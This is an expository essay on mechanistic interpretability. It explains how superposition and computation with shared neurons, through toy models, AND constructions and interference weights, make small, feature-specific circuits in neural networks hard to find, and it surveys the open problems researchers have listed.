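# Finding minimal circuits in neural networks whose features share neurons

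## Features, circuits and superposition

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable piece of its computation. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. This work is needed because developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A person can check a small circuit by hand, so researchers want the smallest one that performs the computation. The main obstacle is that a network can use the same neurons for many unrelated purposes.

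### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The activations of a layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

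Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that suits the study of circuits. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every later layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are layers of ordinary neurons. Each attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's.

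The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it and reading from it. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 neurons per dimension have been able to write to the stream, and about 100 more per dimension can still read from it.

### Features and circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying single neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. They found neurons that respond to curves in one orientation, and a neuron that responds to cars. They called such a property a feature, and claimed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction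 gives the feature's value.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. Defining a feature as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car, and defining it as any property that humans understand would exclude properties that networks have discovered but people haven't. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Sharkey and colleagues still found formal definitions elusive in 2025. In practice, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space.

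Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. The car neuron, for example, uses features from previous layers to detect wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the circuit for curves, early curve detectors excite later ones of similar orientation at every point along the curve and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. Once we know what the neurons at both ends of a weight represent, we can interpret the weight too. Later researchers also build circuits from other components, such as attention heads, so "unit" is a convenient word for whatever a circuit consists of.

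Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and observing how the output changes. They may set the unit to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count ablation among the interventions that can support a causal claim in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Reading a feature from the activations is weaker evidence, because the activations may contain information that the network never uses.

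### Neurons with several meanings

Circuits are easiest to find when each neuron stands for one feature, but many neurons respond to several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something subtle in common by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Attention heads can be polysemantic too.

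Circuits are hard to analyze when neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight covers 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can consider them separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. Olah and colleagues saw something like this in a network where one layer has a dedicated car neuron and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network uses fewer neurons.

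High-dimensional geometry makes the saving possible. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for a number of *almost* perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n. The price is interference. Suppose feature i has value fᵢ and direction wᵢ, each direction of length one, so that the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … Reading feature i with a dot product gives

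wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the desired value. The sum is interference from every other active feature, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with wᵢ.

The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) has two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder (any procedure for turning h back into feature values) must recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. The definition rightly leaves out neurons, since polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. For example, if two features each have their own neuron and we rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees, the neurons' activations become (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features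 do not interfere and rotating back recovers both values exactly.

Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with the stream's axes. In an MLP layer, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect training to line features up with neurons, but often it doesn't.

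### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and a single number to store them in. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in trained models, and Shi and colleagues work it out exactly. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 (on) or 0 (off), and store them as

h = f₁ − f₂

Read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, there are four cases:

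| Features on | How often | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is right in the first three rows and wrong in the last, where it gives both features as off. If each feature is independently on with probability p = 0.01, exactly one is on in about 2% of cases and both are on in 0.01%. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and dropping the second would make the second feature's reading wrong 1% of the time. For any p, the expected squared error is 2p² for sharing the dimension and p for dropping the second feature. Sharing therefore has the lower error when p is below 0.5, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

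Alternating interference occurs when one feature is on and the other is off, so the readout for the absent feature should be zero. The ReLU removes this interference completely because the leak is negative and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are on. No decoder can recover them then, because h is 0, the same as when neither is on. If features can take intermediate values, the loss can be partial. With f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 0.4, for example, h is 0.5, so the readout gives a weakened first feature and no second one. Rare features can share a neuron because simultaneous interference has probability p², which is much smaller than the probability of alternating interference, close to 2p.

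The ReLU is essential because the best readout that is linear in h explains exactly half of the variance of each feature, however small p is. The features f₁ and f₂ contribute equally to the variation in h, and a linear rule cannot separate them. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to detect some property, may score badly even when the property is present.

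The same method can represent three features in a plane, using unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. When only the first feature is on, at strength t, the three raw readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU gives the correct values by setting the negative readings to zero. When two features are equally on, each is read at half strength. When all three are equally on, the vectors cancel and the input looks the same as one with no features on.

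Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements in small artificial networks. They generated lists of feature values, passed each list through a layer with fewer dimensions, and trained the network to recover the original list, with a ReLU at the output. One network had five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

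Their analysis of the training objective explains the opposite pairs. When only feature i is on, at full strength, the false reading on feature j adds (wⱼ · wᵢ)² to the loss in a linear network (leaving out the bias), and ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)² in the network with a ReLU, where bⱼ is the output bias. With the ReLU, a negative overlap therefore adds nothing to the loss when one feature is on at a time, and a slightly negative bias keeps small positive overlaps from adding anything either. Which features share a dimension depends on which features occur together. The network gave perpendicular directions to features that always came on together, when there was room, and opposite directions to features that never did, much as with the cars and the dogs.

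It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful.

### Storing features and computing them

In the examples so far, the features already exist, and the narrow layer only has to store them until something reads them out. In a transformer, the obvious place for this is the residual stream. Computing in superposition is a harder task, in which the layer has to produce new features that are non-linear functions of its inputs, using fewer neurons than there are features to produce.

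Elhage and colleagues tried the second task with absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network can compute the absolute value of one input exactly with two neurons. Their network learned this solution when it had three inputs and six neurons. They then gave a network 100 inputs and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. When the inputs were usually non-zero, each neuron served one input. As they made non-zero values rarer, a few neurons began to serve several of the less important inputs. When each input was non-zero only once in a thousand cases, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network gave approximate but still useful answers.

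The weights in one of these networks show how one neuron can serve two features. The neuron receives the first input with weight 2 and the second with weight −½, and passes its activation to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. The products have size 1, so each input, when active alone, reaches its own output at the right strength. Each input also leaks into the other's output, but by different amounts. A first input of 1 adds a false 4 to the second output, while a second input of −1 adds only ¼ to the first. Another neuron serves only to correct for this sharing. It pushes the second output strongly down whenever the first input is positive, and the output ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

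Shi and colleagues also report a theoretical result that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. Explicit constructions show how to compute many functions with shared neurons. They matter for circuits because the computation itself uses the shared neurons.

### What researchers want from a small circuit

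The practical aim is to find a circuit that is small enough for a person to understand and specific to one computation. Olah and colleagues argued that claims about a whole network are hard to make precise and harder to test, whereas someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. If the circuit is small enough, such claims become questions of mathematics. They were able to use their understanding of a curve detector's circuit to set its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. The drawback is that a claim about curve detectors covers very little of what the network does.

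Superposition makes it hard to find a circuit that is specific to one feature. In the two-feature example, the only unit is h. Setting h to zero to learn how the first feature affects the rest of the network also removes the second feature, so any change in the output could come from either. This one-unit circuit is minimal in the crudest of the several senses researchers use, but it still carries both features. Elhage and colleagues thought the early circuit work on InceptionV1 had been possible only because it studied weights between neurons with a single meaning. They noted that such neurons seem to be rare in language models.

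## How networks compute with shared neurons, and why this hides small circuits

Several groups have worked out how much a layer can compute with shared neurons. Their constructions show what a circuit could look like in a network that computes in superposition.

### Every pair of features at once

The standard test case is for a layer to compute the logical AND of every pair of m features, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). One neuron can compute the AND of one pair, since ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 in the other three cases. With one neuron per pair, each pair's circuit is a single neuron, but 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons.

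In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are on at a time. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are on. To get the AND of features A and B, we average the activations of all the neurons that read both.

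Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads any given feature with probability 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs, and about 25 neurons read both A and B. The average reading for "A and B" depends on which features are on:

| Features on | Average reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | 1.05 |
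| C and D | 0.0025 |

In the third row, a neuron that reads A and B becomes active only if it also reads C, and one in twenty of these neurons does. The false reading is small enough to ignore, and the layer has computed 499,500 ANDs with a fiftieth as many neurons. These readings are averages. Some pairs will share fewer than 25 neurons, or more of their shared neurons than usual will read C, and the readings for those pairs will be worse.

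Hänni and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every pair of features and every input with at most s features on. In a layer of d neurons, they connect each neuron to each of the m features with probability (log m)²/√d. About (log m)⁴ neurons are then connected to both features in any pair, regardless of the layer's width. The chance that one of these neurons is also connected to a third feature shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and so does the error. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires a width proportional to 1/ε², which depends on m only through powers of log m.

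That result assumes that each feature arrives on its own input. If the features arrive in superposition, reading them adds interference before the AND begins, and the width rises to about √m/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors. With many layers, the errors of one layer also become the inputs of the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer to shrink the interference. With this addition, a network about m^(2/3)·s² neurons wide can imitate a deep logical circuit with m gates in each layer. Their abstract gives the m^(2/3) rate for the all-pairs task too, although their theorem for a single layer gives the lower √m. Without the logarithmic factors, ε and s, the growth looks like this:

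| | 1,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | 499,500 | about 500 billion |
| m^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| √m | 32 | 1,000 |

If the number of features m grows a thousandfold, the number of pairs grows a millionfold, but the number of neurons, scaling as m^(2/3), grows only a hundredfold.

These growth rates should not be used as estimates for real layers, because the logarithmic factors are very large. Shi and colleagues point out that the factor (log m)⁸ in the theorem for separate inputs is about 25 billion for a million features, with logarithms to base 2. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, nearly 200 times the number of neurons needed to give every pair its own. The theorem therefore guarantees no saving at that size, although the average case in the example above already saves many neurons.

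### How many functions fit into a layer

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, looked for the smallest number of neurons that any such scheme could use. In their version of the task, a network must compute the AND of each pair in a given list of m′ pairs, in order. The architecture is fixed, and only the weights may change from one list to another.

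If the network makes no mistakes, the lower bound follows from counting. A list of 1,000 different pairs can be put in 1,000! orders, and specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. The weights must hold those bits, because nothing else in the network depends on the list. At eight bits per weight, the network needs at least 1,067 weights, which fit in a 33-by-33 matrix. In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, so a network made of a few n-by-n matrices needs n to be at least about √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that err on some inputs, and it holds for any activation function. They also built a network that computes the ANDs exactly with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, which is close to the minimum.

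So n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features in this sense. A layer can *store* exponentially many features, and before this result, no known result ruled out computing that many too. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good guide to how many features it computes.

Hänni and colleagues compute about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons. Shi and colleagues explain why this does not violate the bound. The all-pairs task is always the same, so the weights do not need to record which list somebody chose. The width of the layer also leaves out the readout, which needs its own weights to pick out each pair.

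### Packing whole circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, generalized from ANDs to any computation that a small network can perform. They fitted many small networks, each representing a circuit, into a large network with too few neurons to give each circuit its own. This works only if few circuits are active on any input and each circuit can tolerate some noise. Each neuron of a small network has several copies in the large network, and each neuron of the large network holds copies from many circuits. Averaging over a neuron's copies recovers the right value as long as other active circuits disturb only a few of those copies.

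Their calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, because the noise would have grown too quickly. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repaired it with a more careful arrangement. Neurons from the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network, neurons from two different circuits share at most one, and the sharing partners change from layer to layer. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each circuit has d, and z circuits are active at once, the largest number of circuits that fits is roughly

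T = D² / (z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, that is 2,500 circuits, whereas only 100 would fit if each had its own neurons. In practice the limit would be lower. By their estimate, and ignoring constants, the typical noise in an active circuit at the second layer is √(zTd²/D²), which is about 0.2 for 250 circuits and 0.7 for 2,500. A signal of size 1 would be hard to use with that much noise.

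Most of the noise arises indirectly, when active circuits leak into inactive ones through shared neurons and the leak returns to the active ones in the next layer. To limit this, Linsefors and Bushnaq use the flat part of the ReLU. The neurons of an inactive circuit sit at or below zero, so a small disturbance doesn't get through. Neurons that serve an active circuit have to let both signal and noise through. Each circuit must therefore use only a small fraction of the network's neurons.

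Linsefors tentatively expects the same of any multilayer network of this kind that computes in superposition. In her unfinished experiments, one-layer toy models connected circuits to few neurons only after she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. If she is right, a one-layer toy model can leave out one of the main pressures on a deep network.

*Rotations in Superposition* reports that the framework worked with hand-coded weights when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. Circuits have to share neurons only when their total width, Td, is greater than the large network's width, D. Both conditions can hold only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit, so networks small enough to run on a laptop allowed little superposition.

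### Does training find such solutions?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Readable ANDs in a trained layer would not show that training had found them, because Hänni and colleagues proved that even with random weights, a wide enough layer makes the AND of every pair readable. To read the AND of A and B, we add up the neurons on which A and B have weights of the same sign and subtract the neurons on which their signs differ. When both features are on, same-sign weights reinforce each other and opposite weights partly cancel, so the difference is positive. Otherwise it averages to zero. A probe could therefore find an AND that training never produced and that no later layer uses.

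Researchers have disputed whether a model with 50 neurons and 100 features learns to compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues built the model in 2025 to test parameter decomposition, a family of methods that splits a network's weights into components. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network has to output the ReLU of every input. One neuron can do this for one input, so an obvious strategy is to get 50 features exactly right and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is non-zero, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this and responded to all 100 features, which looked like computation in superposition.

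Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk of the architecture. A fixed random matrix first spreads the 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose turns the result back into 100 outputs. A residual connection also carries the inputs straight across. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so every input comes back with a little of the others mixed in, and the neurons have to make up for this. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole arrangement is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

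y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the unintended mixing.

When they set M to zero, the network did no better than the strategy of ignoring half the features. A network first trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it, so the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a scale of about 0.03, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along M's 50 leading directions. Hand-built weights based on M alone beat the obvious strategy but did not match the trained network, so some of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, I see no way to defend the original claim for this model, since the advantage disappears without the mixing.

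In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got a different result from a similar network. They removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. To see why the loss matters, suppose a network can either get one feature right and be wrong by 1 on another, or be wrong by 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring a feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the fourth-power loss favours sharing.

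The trained networks followed this pattern. With squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the obvious strategy's loss was 28 times as high as the network's. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly across the features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained most of how the network works. Each feature has a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that it excites with weights of about 0.34. Its weights to all the other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, so they turn a pattern of active neurons back into a feature. To test this, the researchers moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons, for every pair of features with codewords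 of the same length. The strongest output was always the second feature.

The exact choice of neurons for each codeword hardly matters. A simplified network needs only three numbers besides the codewords: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times the original with the trained network's codewords, and 1.12 times with artificial codewords designed so that features shared few neurons. The trained network makes each output about 19% too small, which reduces the leakage into features that are off.

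This is good evidence that training can produce shared codes much like those of Hänni and colleagues, but it comes from one layer, one simple task and an unusual loss. Elhage and colleagues' small absolute-value networks also learned to share neurons, and Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their own techniques in small trained networks. Trained networks can also learn quite different codes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that theoretical constructions mostly rely on weights that are nearly all zero, but its own toy model of the all-pairs task has dense circuits. Nobody has yet shown how much of a large language model's computation takes any of these forms.

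### Deleting one feature's neurons

We can use the 50-neuron network to work out how sharing affects a small circuit. Suppose each of 100 features uses six of the 50 neurons, chosen at random, which is close to what training produced. Each neuron then serves 12 features on average.

Now delete the six neurons of one feature. Another feature escapes only if all six of its own neurons are among the 44 that remain, which has probability

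(44/50) · (43/49) · (42/48) · (41/47) · (40/46) · (39/45) ≈ 0.44

So the deletion touches about 55 of the other 99 features. Most of them lose only one neuron:

| Neurons lost | Expected number of other features |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 |
| 1 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 12.7 |
| 3 or more | 1.7 |

If the output averages over a feature's six neurons, a feature that loses one of them comes out a sixth too weak.

Whether a test reveals the damage to other features depends on its inputs. If only the target feature is on, the deletion appears to affect nothing else, because the damaged features are off and contribute nothing to the output. On more natural inputs, where each feature is on 2% of the time, at least one of the 55 damaged features is on alongside the target about two-thirds of the time. The change in the output is then partly due to those features.

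The opposite experiment can also mislead. If we keep the six neurons and delete the other 44, the target feature still comes through at full strength, so the six neurons appear to be its circuit. But they also carry parts of 55 other features. Although the circuit is small and faithful on the inputs tested, it is not specific to one computation, and no other set of whole neurons would be.

### Interference in the weights

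A weight between two neurons that each serve 12 features covers 144 possible connections between features. We can try to separate these by using the directions of two features to compute the weight between them. The result still contains interference, for much the same reason that a reading of the activations does.

Suppose feature j in one layer has direction wⱼ, feature k in the next layer has direction vₖ, and the intended connection between them has strength Gₖⱼ. The simplest weight matrix that contains all the intended connections is W = Σ Gₖⱼ vₖwⱼᵀ. If all directions have length one, the weight we measure from feature i to feature l is

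vₗᵀWwᵢ = Gₗᵢ + Σ Gₖⱼ (vₗ · vₖ)(wⱼ · wᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the *other* intended connections. The first term is the connection we want, and the sum is an interference weight. It can be large even if the network has no use for any connection between i and l.

Suppose two layers each have 10,000 features, with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and each feature in the first layer has one intended connection of strength 1 to a different feature in the next. Interference weights then have a typical size of about 0.11. The network can still work because only a few features are on at once, so the noise at each output is small compared with a signal of 1. Finding the intended connections by reading the weights is much harder, because there are 100 million pairs of features and only 10,000 intended connections. By chance, roughly 300,000 of the other pairs have weights above 0.3. Intended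 connections of strength 1 would stand out, but one of strength 0.3 would be indistinguishable from interference.

Researchers at Anthropic have come to regard this as a central problem. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), describes it as an obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example. It was the researchers' main reason for studying attribution graphs, which estimate how the active units influence each other on a single prompt. Most features are inactive on any one prompt and send nothing along their weights, so most of the interference disappears, but the resulting explanation covers only that prompt.

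A 2026 follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, reports the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss. The researchers removed individual weights between features and measured whether the loss rose, meaning the weight was helpful, or fell, meaning it was harmful. They found helpful and harmful weights of every size. Keeping only the largest weights is therefore an unreliable way to find a circuit, since it can keep interference and discard connections that matter.

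This also complicates the aim of reproducing the network's output. A harmful interference weight affects the output, so a circuit without it may imitate the network less closely. Including the weight makes the circuit larger and harder to understand by adding a part that serves no purpose.

### One computation in many neurons

Sharing also increases the number of neurons in each circuit. With one neuron per pair, the circuit for "A and B" is one neuron. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the circuit has about 25 neurons, and each also contributes to more than a thousand other ANDs. Hänni and colleagues expect that in a network that relies heavily on superposition, few features will be confined to one neuron or a handful. Circuits of this size are still compatible with the prediction that each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons, since 25 out of 10,000 is 0.25%.

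The copies are partly interchangeable, so there may be no unique smallest circuit. Suppose a feature has six neurons, each with an activation of 1 when the feature is on, and the next layer treats the feature as on if their average is above one half. Any four of the six are enough, because four active neurons give an average of 0.67, while three give exactly 0.5. No neuron can be removed from a set of four, so all 15 such sets are minimal. Ablating one neuron at a time would suggest that none of the six is needed. The spare neurons are still useful, because they protect the feature when other features interfere.

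These difficulties would matter less if circuits in real language models used few neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that they do, and repeats a case study from earlier work on learned features, with similar results using plain neurons. A short list of neurons would be easier to check by hand, but those neurons might not be specific to the computation. In the trained 50-neuron network, a single active feature excites only about a ninth of the neurons, yet each of those neurons is also used for about ten other features.

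## The open problems researchers have listed

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts by Neel Nanda (2022), includes the question of whether a feature in a language model uses a few neurons or many. One post is about superposition. Nanda thought computing with shared neurons was more important than storing features in the residual stream, and he was also much more confused about it. He did not find it obvious that a network benefits from computing this way, because the non-linear function makes interference between features much worse.

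Nanda later added a note that sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which of these problems matter. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that these directions are the features. About a year and a half after the series began, the interpretability team at Apollo Research wrote that many of the series' project ideas were no longer at what some researchers considered the frontier. The problems about shared neurons are still relevant, because knowing the directions is not enough to explain how the neurons compute them.

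Two later works cover more ground. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review appeared in a journal in September 2025, combined the views of nearly thirty researchers, including Nanda. In 2026, Shi and colleagues assessed what had become of fifty questions, some from that review and some from the 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues:

| Verdict | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Answered | 2 |
| Partly answered | 31 |
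| Negative finding | 6 |
| Reformulated | 3 |
| Open | 8 |

The two full answers are modest. Researchers can write down the exact best solution of one toy model, and they have run sparse autoencoders on very large language models. All six negative findings concern what sparse autoencoders recover. Shi and colleagues give their evidence for only 17 of the 50 verdicts. Of the other 33, 28 are "partly answered", which is too vague to interpret without the evidence.

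### What counts as the circuit

Nanda asks whether a feature is represented by few or many neurons. To find out, he proposes choosing one feature of a polysemantic neuron in a one-layer language model and finding every neuron that represents it. Replacing the activations of only those neurons should then leave the model completely unable to detect the feature.

This test does not quite fit the request. In the earlier example of a feature with six interchangeable neurons, all six represent the feature, any four are enough to detect it, and setting any three to zero hides it. A researcher could therefore report a circuit of six, four or three neurons, depending on the definition.

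Most circuit research starts from a task instead of a feature. In the usual procedure, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task and a set of inputs, treat the network as a graph of components, use interventions to find the part of the graph that matters, and work out what each component does. They then judge the circuit by its faithfulness (how closely it approximates the whole network's behaviour), minimality (whether it contains unnecessary parts) and completeness (whether it omits important parts). These aims can conflict. The set of six neurons is complete but not minimal, and a set of four is minimal but omits two neurons that do the same work.

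One objection to finding a circuit for a task is that people choose the task, and the network may not divide up its work in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that a circuit can approximate the network well on average but badly on individual inputs. For example, if a circuit's score for the right answer is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its average score matches the network's even though every individual score is off by 2. They suggest that researchers might do better to learn from the network how it divides its work.

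Some components also reduce performance on the task, for instance by lowering the score of the right answer. A search for the parts that perform best will leave them out, even though they help determine the network's output. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on whether researchers want to explain the network's success or its actual output.

Shi and colleagues also ask how many features a layer can hold if we count only those that affect behaviour. Counting them requires rules for which candidates are distinct, which interventions are allowed, how large an effect matters, and which other behaviours must stay the same. Without such rules, rescaling one feature could produce any number of new ones. Defining a circuit that is specific to one feature requires similar choices.

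### Which units to search among

For Sharkey and colleagues, a central unsolved problem is how to divide a network into parts. A circuit can only be as clear as its parts, but neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, and whole layers are too coarse. Older methods that look for the main directions of variation in the activations cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, so they cannot undo superposition. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders and similar methods.

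These methods are supposed to find features, but features still lack a formal definition. Sharkey and colleagues would like to derive one from a theory of why networks generalise to new inputs, because they want to understand the structures behind generalisation. So far, such theories either have not produced mathematical objects that are easy to use for this purpose or have not been connected to interpretability. Attempts to build on formal theories of causation have not settled on a standard unit either. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a confused concept can still be useful in the meantime.

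Nanda asked for toy models that break the usual assumptions, either because their features are not directions, because they have no definite number of features, or because their activations cannot be split into separately understandable parts. He also asked for a task on which networks can learn several different sets of features. Features that are not directions are hard to recognise, because a network without a direction for a feature may have computed it in some other form or may only have the information needed to compute it later. Nanda suggested that one sign that the network has computed the feature would be that it uses the feature in later computation without ever representing it as a direction.

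The superposition hypothesis also needs firmer support, because sparse dictionary learning depends on it. If the hypothesis is only a useful approximation, Sharkey and colleagues think there may be better ways to divide up a network, perhaps ones that account for how features are arranged or how structure develops during training. They also note that researchers have studied how networks store features in superposition much more than how networks compute with those features.

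Shi and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and they propose a way to measure it. Their packing degree is the number of features that a decoder can recover from a layer to a given accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would show that those features are in superposition. The result depends on the decoder. In the example of two features in one dimension, each active 1% of the time, the ReLU readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance and the best linear readout explains half. If we require 95%, the packing degree is 2 with the ReLU readout and 0 with the linear one.

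They found no such measurement for any trained network. Making one would require an agreed list of features. Showing that the value is 1 or less would be even harder, because it requires a limit on what every permitted decoder could recover, and one decoder's failure does not establish that limit.

Sharkey and colleagues list several limits of sparse dictionary learning:

- The reconstructions lose too much. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error but costs more, and in the extreme it would have one direction for every data point.
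- The training rewards sparsity, on the assumption that a description with fewer active directions is easier to understand. With enough pressure towards sparsity, that assumption can fail.
- The directions depend on the training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good directions for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them.
- The method describes activations, whereas the mechanism is in the weights. Directions for a layer's inputs and outputs do not explain how the layer gets from one to the other.

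For finding circuits, I think the last of these is the most serious, because a better dictionary would not solve it.

The six negative findings of Shi and colleagues add to these doubts. In the cases studied, there was no uniquely right number of directions, the learned directions could be mixtures of features, and a good score on the training objective did not guarantee that the network's own directions had been found. Shi and colleagues ask which objects could be identified from the activations at all, without concluding that every future method will fail. For example, some language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot describe. A proof that an object can be recovered would have to state what conditions the data must meet. Alternatively, someone could show that two different objects produce the same data, in which case no method could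 choose between them without further assumptions.

A unit may also extend over several layers. Nanda asked for a toy model that has to compute in superposition through more than one layer of ReLUs, and suggested the function max(|x|, |y|). But this function does not need a second layer, because

max(|x|, |y|) = ½(|x + y| + |x − y|)

and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. Four neurons in one layer are enough. A better choice would be max(x, y, 0). If the output is a weighted sum of neurons in a single layer, each neuron can bend the function only along a whole straight line in the plane of x and y. This function bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, so one layer cannot produce it.

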